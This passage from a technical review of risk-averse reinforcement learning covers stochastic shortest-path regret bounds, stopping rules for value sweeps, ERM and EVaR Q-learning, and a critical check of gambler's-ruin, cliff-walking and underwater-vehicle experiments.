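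Their algorithm plans for a limited number of steps, adds a terminal cost if the robot hasn't reached the goal by then, and repeats the plan until it does. Repeating is safe if the planned cost from every state is no higher than the terminal cost. In the latch example with a waiting action at 0.05 a step, a 20-step plan of trying throughout has a planned cost of 2.12 when the terminal cost is 3. The true cost therefore can't exceed 2.12, and it is 2. When the terminal cost is 0.5, the best 20-step plan is to wait, at a planned cost of 1.5. This is more than 0.5, so the check fails. That is the correct result, because repeating the plan would mean waiting forever.

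### Without a simulator

A robot that learns from its own runs can't freely choose which states to sample. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples it needs can then grow exponentially, as A^min(B, S − 3)/ε. With A = 5 actions, B = 10 and S ≥ 13 states, that is about 490 million samples at ε = 0.02. The number is so large because the robot almost never reaches some of the states. If it does reach them, it has no data about what to do there, and a bad policy may lose an enormous amount of reward.

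Learning becomes efficient again if the robot can finish from any state at a fixed cost J, as it can by calling a person. But the proven bound on the number of samples is weak at ordinary accuracies. For the robot with 20 states, a minimum cost of 0.05 and J = 3, its main term is 40 million samples. A second term, treated as less important because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks, is about 650 billion. The main term is larger only when ε is below about one in a million. No one has shown that the second term has to be so large.

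### Learning on the job

A robot that keeps learning while it works never has to commit to one policy. Researchers usually judge such a learner by its regret, the extra cost it incurs over K runs compared with the best policy that reaches the goal. In the example with free waiting, the robot can wait for a while in each run, accept a cost of 0.5 if nothing happens, and continue testing in the next run. Low regret is therefore possible even where Chen and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a good final policy. They also point out that the usual way of turning low regret into a good policy fails here, because the learner may change policies in the middle of a run, and a policy it dropped might never have reached the goal.

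*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2019) gave the first algorithm for general shortest-path problems whose average regret per run falls to zero. It assumes the costs are known and positive. Each run starts with the policy that would have the lowest expected cost in the most favourable model consistent with the data. If the run lasts too long, the algorithm switches to policies chosen only to reach the goal quickly.

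In run k, the switch comes once the chance that the robot is still going, under the favourable model, is at most 1/√k. If each try at the latch has a 0.1 chance of success under that model, the switch comes after about 22 tries in the hundredth run and 44 in the ten-thousandth. For tasks in which the robot can get stuck for good, Tarbouriech and colleagues add a reset at a fixed cost. They also show that if every step has the same cost, an existing learner for average reward works when the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for each success and then sends it back to the start.

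Their regret bound grows with √K but gets worse as the minimum cost of a step shrinks. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path*, removed the minimum cost from the main term and handled zero-cost steps by adding a small artificial cost. They also proved that in the worst case, every learner's regret is at least proportional to B√(SAK). Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*, closed most of the remaining gap with a bound whose main term is √((B² + B)SAK). Their algorithm needs an upper bound on the best policy's time to the goal, which the designer can calculate from B if every step has a positive minimum cost. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues report that *Stochastic Shortest Path* (2021) later reached a comparable regret bound without needing to know this upper limit on time. Chen and colleagues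 prove, however, that without it the regret must still depend on the best policy's time to the goal in the worst case.

For the robot with 20 states and B = 2, the main term of the 2021 bound is about 2,450 over 10,000 runs, or 0.25 per run, before constants and logarithms. But the bound also has a term that doesn't grow with √K, which is about 50 million if the best policy takes 10 steps on average. A robot that called a person every time, at a cost of 3 instead of 2, would have a regret of only 10,000 over the same runs. These theorems describe how regret grows over a very large number of runs, and they are little help in predicting a robot's regret over its first few thousand.

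### When to stop the sweeps

A learner that builds a model from its samples still has to plan with that model. Planning often stops when a sweep changes no value by more than a small amount d. With a discount factor γ, the remaining error is then at most γd/(1 − γ), but without discounting it can be very large even when d is small.

For the trap with p = 0.001, the undiscounted sweep is V ← 0.001 + 0.999V. Starting from zero, the first sweep changes V by 0.001. A planner that stops when V changes by less than 0.01 therefore stops after this sweep, with a value of 0.001 instead of 1. If the robot could give up for a sure reward of 0.5, the planner would need 693 sweeps before V exceeded 0.5 and it chose trying to escape. At γ = 0.99, stopping after the first sweep leaves an error of at most 0.099, and the true value is 0.091.

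Tarbouriech and colleagues note that their stopping rule doesn't bound the distance to the true value. They make it safe by tying the threshold to the smallest cost, which also works for ordinary planning. Suppose all costs are positive, the sweeps start from zero, and the planner stops when a sweep adds at most 1% of the smallest cost to any state's estimate. The resulting policy would cost no more than the estimate if every step cost 1% less, so its actual cost is at most 1/0.99 times the estimate, or about 1% more. For a latch that opens with probability 0.001 and costs 0.2 per try, this rule takes about 4,600 sweeps and gives an estimate of 198, when the true cost is 200. The rule doesn't apply to the trap, because every attempt there has zero cost.

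Sweeping for too long on an inaccurate model can be just as misleading. Baldan and colleagues give an example that amounts to a trap with no way out. The true value is zero, but the estimated model has an escape probability of 1/n. As the sweeps continue, the computed value converges to 1, however large n is. At n = 10,000, it is about 0.01 after 100 sweeps and 0.63 after 10,000. If the planner does only √n sweeps on each model, the computed values approach zero as the models improve. But choosing a suitable number of sweeps requires knowing how far the estimated model is from the truth.

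Counting transitions never produces a false escape, because the robot can't observe an impossible move, but optimistic learners add false escapes on purpose. In Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper, the favourable model gives every action some chance of leading straight to the goal. Restarting the sweeps for each new model also discards earlier work, so Baldan and colleagues prefer the vanishing discount to a limit on the number of sweeps.

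### Learning ERM one sample at a time

Q-learning avoids building a model. It stores a value q(s,a) for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step. If the robot takes action a in state s, gets a reward r and arrives in s′, the temporal-difference error is

z = r + max over actions a′ of q(s′,a′) − q(s,a).

Ordinary Q-learning adds ηz to q(s,a), where η is a small step size. This works for the mean because the mean minimizes the average squared distance from the samples, and each update is a small step towards reducing that squared distance.

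Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the method to ERM and EVaR without a discount. They use the fact that ERM also minimises an average loss, though a different one:

ℓ(z) = (exp(−βz) − 1)/β + z.

To see this, let y be the estimate and X the random return. The average of ℓ(X − y) is smallest where its slope in y is zero, which happens when the average of exp(−β(X − y)) equals 1. Solving for y gives −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], the definition of ERM. The loss is larger for returns below the estimate than for returns equally far above it. At β = 0.1, a return 10 below the estimate adds 7.18 to the loss, compared with 3.68 for a return 10 above.

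Replacing the squared error with this loss gives the update in their Algorithm 1:

q(s,a) ← q(s,a) − η(exp(−βz) − 1).

(The paper also gives a formula for ordinary Q-learning, but with the sign of the step reversed.) In the latch example with β = 0.25, suppose the current estimate for trying is −2 and η = 0.05.

| Result of the try | Probability | Error z | Change in ordinary Q-learning | Change in ERM Q-learning |
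|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latch stays stuck | 0.9 | −0.2 + (−2) − (−2) = −0.2 | −0.010 | −0.0026 |
| Latch opens | 0.1 | −0.2 + 0 − (−2) = 1.8 | +0.090 | +0.0181 |
| Average | | | 0 | −0.0005 |

The mean total is −2, so in ordinary Q-learning the changes cancel on average when the estimate is −2. In ERM Q-learning, the estimate drifts down to −2.68, the ERM of the total, where the changes also cancel on average. The ERM changes are smaller because the update is close to ηβz for small errors, so a learner with a very small β needs much larger step sizes to make progress.

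For EVaR, the algorithm searches a grid of β values, as the planner does when the model is known, and learns a separate table for each value. Every sample updates all the tables, so a finer grid needs more computation but no more samples.

### Convergence without a contraction

The usual proof that Q-learning converges relies on the Bellman operator being a contraction, but the ERM operator may not be one. At the latch with β = 0.25, a sweep multiplies small errors by 0.946 if the estimate is near −2.68 and by 0.9993 if it is near −20. The factor approaches 1 as the estimate falls, so no single bound below 1 holds for all estimates.

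Su and colleagues rely instead on monotonicity, which means that raising every estimate never lowers the result of a sweep. Raising every estimate by g also raises the result by at most g. Together, these properties keep errors from growing but don't make them shrink, so the proof also needs a unique solution and estimates that stay bounded. The poster *Risk-averse Total-reward Reinforcement Learning*, by Su, Hau and colleagues, contrasts this with their earlier proof for known models. That proof used a contraction in a weighted norm, a measure of distance that counts some states more than others.

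The theorem guarantees that the estimates converge with probability 1 if the robot keeps trying every action in every state, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, and every error z stays between two limits. The theorem doesn't bound the number of samples the robot needs, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility results.

That number can be very large even for the latch. With step sizes of 1/k on the kth try, which meet the conditions, an estimate that starts at zero would reach only about −0.6 after a million tries at β = 0.25, where the correct value is −2.68. Step sizes of 1/k^0.6 also meet the conditions, and they bring the estimate within about 0.1 of the correct value after 100,000 tries.

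### Limits on the error, and a first value of β

The limits on z are necessary because the exponential caps the effect of positive errors but greatly amplifies large negative ones. With η = 0.05, no positive error can raise the estimate by more than 0.05. If β = 0.25 as well, an error of −16 lowers it by about 2.7, and one of −40 by about 1,100.

Su and colleagues set the limits with a heuristic. They estimate the mean return c and the range of possible returns, then let d be the range squared divided by 8. The limits are plus and minus

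2 × (the larger of |c| and |c − βd|) + the largest reward in size.

The heuristic comes from a bound on ERM that holds only for returns with a limited range, and the latch's return has no lower limit. If the longest run the designer has seen took 71 tries, the observed returns range from −0.2 to −14.2, and the limits at β = 0.25 are about ±16.5. The paper's procedure for estimating the range, as printed, adds up the rewards from every visit to a state and action over all of training, so its estimate depends on both how long the robot has trained and how much the return varies from run to run.

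If z goes outside the limits, the algorithm sets the value to minus infinity and treats β as too high. Su and colleagues warn that overly narrow limits can prevent a good solution, while overly wide ones delay the detection of an infinite risk. For example, at β = 0.6, the ERM of trying the latch is minus infinity, and the same heuristic gives limits of about ±33.6. With step sizes of 1/k^0.6, the estimate is still about −7 after 100,000 tries, which looks like an ordinary value. An error first crosses the limit after around 19 million tries.

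Choosing β₀, the smallest β on the EVaR grid, raises a similar problem. The planner lowers β₀ until the best ERM is close to the best mean, but doing this with Q-learning would take several runs. Su and colleagues instead set β₀ to 8δ divided by the range squared, where δ is the acceptable error in EVaR. They say it is unclear whether β₀ can be bounded in advance without a model. For the latch at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a range of 14 gives a β₀ of about 0.004 and a grid of some 5,600 values, compared with the 461 that were enough with a known model. Underestimating the range would be worse, because the grid might then leave out the best β.

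The convergence proof covers only tables with a separate entry for each state and action, and the paper's tests, including one on a cliff-walking grid, also use tables. Su and colleagues point out that the update is a gradient step, so a designer could use it to train a neural network, but they don't prove whether it would then converge. A robot that learns from camera images would need such a network because the images almost never repeat exactly.

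## What the risk-averse experiments compare and show

According to the overview in Su's dissertation, the experiments suggest that total reward could be a better choice than discounting for many kinds of risk-averse task. An experiment could support this only by comparing the policies that the two criteria produce on the same task. The one-state example is the only experiment that includes both criteria, but it has a single action, so there are no different policies to compare. The other experiments vary the level of caution and use total reward throughout.

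| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | Does it compare total with discounted reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state example | The criterion and β | The only available action | Yes, but with no choice of policy |
| Gambler's ruin | The risk level α | Total reward and EVaR | No |
| Cliff walking | The risk level α, the random seed and the number of samples | Total reward and EVaR | No |

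The dissertation's closing chapter is more cautious. It says that the results "indicate" an advantage, that the experiment uses only the gambler's task, and that tests on other benchmarks and practical problems are future work. The theorem on stationary policies gives a designer a reason to prefer total reward for ERM and EVaR, but the experiments provide no evidence that a robot trained with total reward performs better than one trained with a discount.

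Hau and colleagues' tests on discounted problems have the opposite gap. They compare algorithms and risk measures, but always with a discount.

### Gambler's ruin

In Su and colleagues' version of this task, a gambler starts with a capital between 1 and 7, chosen uniformly at random. On each turn the gambler can quit and keep the capital, or bet any whole amount up to all of it. A bet wins with probability 0.68. The game also ends if the capital reaches 7 or falls to zero. The only reward comes at the end and equals the final capital, except that going broke gives −1.

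The experiments compute the policy with the highest EVaR at each of four risk levels and simulate 7,000 runs of each policy. At α = 0.2, the gambler always quits immediately, so the final capital is spread evenly from 1 to 7. At α = 0.4, the gambler bets 1 whenever the capital is above 1 and quits at 1, so every run ends with a capital of 1 or 7. At α = 0.7 and 0.9, every run ends with the gambler either broke or holding 7.

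The task is small enough to check these policies without a simulation. Let r = 0.32/0.68, the odds against winning a bet. A gambler who starts with capital s, bets 1 each time and quits at 1 reaches 7 with probability

(1 − r^(s−1)) / (1 − r⁶).

This averages 74.0% over the seven starting points, and the other 26.0% of runs end with a capital of 1. A gambler who never quits reaches 7 in 87.8% of runs and goes broke in 12.2%. These probabilities are enough to calculate the mean and EVaR of each policy.

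| Policy | Mean | EVaR at α = 0.2 | EVaR at α = 0.4 | EVaR at α = 0.7 | EVaR at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at once | 4.00 | 1.10 | 1.57 | 2.38 | 3.09 |
| Bet 1 each time, quit at 1 | 5.44 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 3.01 | 4.15 |
| Bet 1 each time, never quit | 6.03 | −0.25 | 1.36 | 3.28 | 4.64 |

The type of policy that Su and colleagues report has the highest EVaR in each column, so this experiment passes the check. At α = 0.4, the top two policies differ by only 0.03 in EVaR, although their means differ by 1.44.

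The reason for the switches is easiest to see with ERM. With a capital above 1, one more bet of 1 is better than quitting if

0.68 exp(−β) + 0.32 exp(β) < 1,

which holds for every positive β below log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. A more cautious gambler quits at once. At a capital of 1, a lost bet costs 2 instead of 1, because going broke gives −1 and not zero. The gambler therefore stops risking the last unit at a lower β, about 0.345. EVaR picks its own β for each α, and a lower α leads to a higher β.

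Su and colleagues write that the gambler "makes bigger bets" at α = 0.9. This can be right only in the sense that the gambler bets the last unit instead of quitting. Because the odds favour the gambler, small bets give the best chance of reaching 7. From a capital of 5, betting 1 each time succeeds with probability 98.2%, compared with 96.8% for betting 2 first and then 1 each time. For a gambler who never quits, any bet above 1 lowers both the mean and the EVaR.

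The experiment shows that a lower α makes the gambler more cautious under total reward, and that a person can understand the resulting policies at a glance. It also shows that EVaR and CVaR can differ enough to rank two policies in opposite orders. At α = 0.2, never quitting has a CVaR of 2.13 and quitting at once has a CVaR of 1.29, so a gambler who maximised CVaR would prefer never quitting to quitting at once. The ranking by EVaR is the reverse. The very cautious behaviour at α = 0.2 therefore comes largely from the choice of EVaR.

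### Cliff walking

The cliff task tests the Q-learning algorithm for EVaR. In Su and colleagues' version, an agent on a seven-by-seven grid has to reach a goal in the bottom row, next to a cliff of five cells. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.91 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.03. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2. Stepping into the cliff gives a reward between −0.5 and −0.9, depending on the cell, and sends the agent back to a fixed cell. One other cell gives 0.004, and all remaining steps give zero.

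The experiments used policies learned for α = 0.2 and α = 0.6 in 48,000 simulated runs of up to 20,000 steps each. The policy for α = 0.2 crosses to the last column, well away from the cliff, then goes down to the goal. Near the cliff, both policies move up and away from it.

Two further tests checked how reliable the learning is. Across six random seeds at α = 0.2, the EVaR of the learned policies had a standard deviation of 0.015. The difference between the EVaR from Q-learning and the value from the linear program, which uses the true probabilities, fell to about zero after some 20,000 samples on both the cliff and the gambler's task. On the cliff, that is a little over a hundred samples for each action in each cell. Su repeated the tests at other risk levels. On the cliff, the standard deviation over seeds was 0.021 at α = 0.3, and the difference from the linear program vanished after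 about 20,000 samples at α = 0.4. On the gambler's task at α = 0.3, the difference vanished after about 30,000 samples.

This is good evidence that the algorithm works on small tasks at moderately low α. None of the reported convergence tests uses an α above 0.4, and the results at α = 0.6 contain a serious inconsistency, yet both texts say that the conclusion applies to any α.

### A policy that cannot be optimal

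The figures for the simulated runs are as follows.

| Policy learned for | Range of returns | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | Above 0, up to 2 | 1.92 | 0.228 |
| α = 0.6 | Above −1, up to 2 | −0.074 | 0.228 |

EVaR at any α lies between the worst return and the mean. The policy for α = 0.6 therefore has an EVaR of at most −0.074, its mean return, at every risk level. The policy for α = 0.2 never had a negative return, so its EVaR is above zero at every risk level. If the figures are right, the policy learned for α = 0.2 has a higher EVaR at α = 0.6 than the policy learned for that level. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because with 48,000 runs the standard error of each mean is about 0.001. The dissertation gives the same figures.

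Su and colleagues conclude that the agent with the lower α is more likely to avoid the cliff, but their results suggest that both agents fall about equally often. The means differ by 1.99, almost exactly the reward for reaching the goal, and the standard deviations are identical. If the first policy nearly always reaches the goal and the second almost never does, falls reduce their mean rewards by about 0.08 and 0.07, respectively. A fall lowers the reward by around 0.7, so both agents would fall in roughly one run in ten, which is consistent with their similar behavior near the cliff.

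The printed policy for α = 0.6 supports the same explanation. It has 43 arrows, of which 31 point up, 9 left, 3 right and none down. The goal is in the bottom row, and the only safe cell next to it is the one above. An agent that follows these arrows can therefore enter the goal only when a move goes wrong. From the top of the last column, it would need six downward slips in a row, with a probability of about one in 1.4 billion. Most runs would then reach the limit of 20,000 steps without collecting the reward of 2.

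The cell that gives 0.004 per visit doesn't explain the low mean. An agent that stayed there for most of a run would collect up to 80 in total, far above the highest reported return.

If this explanation is right, the simulation measured a different objective from the one the algorithm optimised. Su and colleagues say that the agent has unlimited steps. Every move can slip in every direction, so every policy eventually reaches the goal with probability 1 and the task is transient. Steps carry no penalty, so reaching the goal adds the same amount to total reward after a dozen steps as after a billion. A policy that wanders at the top of the grid may therefore earn nearly as much total reward as one that goes straight to the goal. It may also earn less, since it could fall several times before a lucky series of slips brings it to the goal. The published figures don't show which is true.

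Su and colleagues could find out why the policy wanders by solving the cliff task at α = 0.6 with the linear program, as they did at other levels, and comparing the exact EVaR of the two policies. If the wandering policy were far from optimal, the learning algorithm or the printed result would be wrong. If it were close to optimal, the reward would be at fault. A penalty of 0.001 per step would then be enough to correct it, because the penalty for wandering for 20,000 steps would total 20, ten times the value of the goal.

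The experiment shows that a policy can be certain to finish eventually but take longer than the robot will last. Su and colleagues don't discuss this, but it is the most useful lesson for a robot designer. A discount would also have pushed the agent towards the goal, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 20,000 steps away is worth almost nothing.

### An underwater robot

*Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (Patel and Ruszczyński, 2026) tests a task closer to real robotics than the gambler and cliff problems. It simulates an underwater vehicle that gathers information at collection points and has to deliver it at transmission points. The amount gathered is random, and the vehicle may be destroyed at any step, so waiting to transmit risks losing all the information on board. A standard graph search plans the routes, and a neural network learns only when to collect and when to transmit.

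The method measures risk again at each step, so it belongs with the nested measures. In its simplest form, the learner draws two independent samples of the next state and uses the worse one. For the earlier gamble, which returns +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, both samples are +10 with probability 0.81. The average of the worse sample is 0.81 × 10 − 0.19 × 10 = 6.2, compared with a mean of 8. Drawing more samples gives a more cautious value, which is 4.58 with three samples and approaches −10 as the number grows. The designer can also mix this value with the mean for milder caution.

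This makes learning simple, because the value is an average over pairs of samples, and one pair gives an unbiased estimate when the values of the next states are known. CVaR applied at each step can't be estimated this way, since it depends on the whole distribution of next states. But the learner needs two independent outcomes of the same action from the same state. A simulator can supply them, but a vehicle on the seabed can't return to the same state and repeat the action.

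Patel and Ruszczyński tested the policies in 300 environments not used in training. The policies also worked on problem sizes that the network had not been trained on. Training with two samples reduced the spread of outcomes on the bad side, and it also improved the mean when the simulator did not match the environment. They explain this by the link between coherent risk measures and an adversary who changes the probabilities, which gives a cautious policy some protection against model errors.

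These results support risk-averse training for a robot whose simulator is imperfect. They don't show whether total or discounted reward is better, because the method uses a discount factor below 1 in its objective, and its basic theory relies on that discount.

In a task that ends, this risk measure might not need the discount. Suppose again that each try at the latch gives a reward of −0.2 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.9. At least one of two sampled tries fails with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so the value without a discount satisfies v = −0.2 + 0.99v, which gives −20. That is ten times the mean loss of 2, but it is finite, whereas nested CVaR at α = 0.5 is minus infinity. With γ = 0.99 the value is about −10, so the two criteria would lead to different decisions if, say, calling a person gave a reward of −15. The underwater task also has a real ending, so it would be a good place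 to compare the criteria.

### The test that would compare the criteria

A direct test of the claim that total reward suits risk-averse robots would use one task with a real ending and one risk measure, such as EVaR at α = 0.1. Some policies would maximise the EVaR of the total reward, and others the EVaR of the discounted reward, with γ set to values such as 0.99 and 0.999. The model would include the ending for all policies, because replacing the ending with discounting is a different practice with known faults. The experimenter would then compare the policies on their undiscounted return.

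If the model is known and the planner is exact, scoring on the undiscounted return favours total reward, because by definition no policy can have a higher EVaR of that return than the one that maximises it. It is still unknown how much discounting lowers the EVaR in this case, and whether the loss is large enough to matter. The Hopper results suggest that either criterion could do better when the robot has to learn from samples. The test should therefore include both a version with a known model and one in which every learner gets the same number of samples.

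The experiment should let the discounted planner use policies that depend on the time step, since its best policy may need to. Otherwise, the results would mix the loss in performance from discounting with the loss from ignoring the time step. Stationary policies are still common among designers who discount rewards, so it would help to report results for those policies separately.

The cliff results also suggest that if a simulation stops runs after some number of steps, the experimenter should report how many runs were unfinished and how much reward they had collected by then. The comparison should also include total reward with a small penalty per step, because discounting may do better only by making the robot hurry. Reporting the mean, the CVaR and the time to finish alongside EVaR would be useful, since a policy can gain a little on one measure and lose a lot on another.

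Gambler's ruin is small enough that we can calculate a version of this test directly. The three policies are the same as before, and the discount on the final reward depends on how many bets the gambler has made. Quitting immediately has no delay, so its EVaR at α = 0.4 stays at 1.57. Betting 1 and quitting at 1 takes four bets on average, so discounting at γ = 0.99 lowers its EVaR from 1.60 to about 1.55, and the gambler now quits immediately.

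Scored without the discount, that decision lowers the EVaR by only 0.03, but it lowers the mean from 5.44 to 4. A discount of 0.99 changes which of the three policies is best only at α = 0.4, where two policies were almost tied, and not at α = 0.2, 0.7 or 0.9. With a discount of 0.999, the choice at α = 0.4 doesn't change either. Over the hundreds of steps in a robot task, a discount of 0.99 shrinks later rewards much more, so the result for the gambler can't replace the test on a robot.
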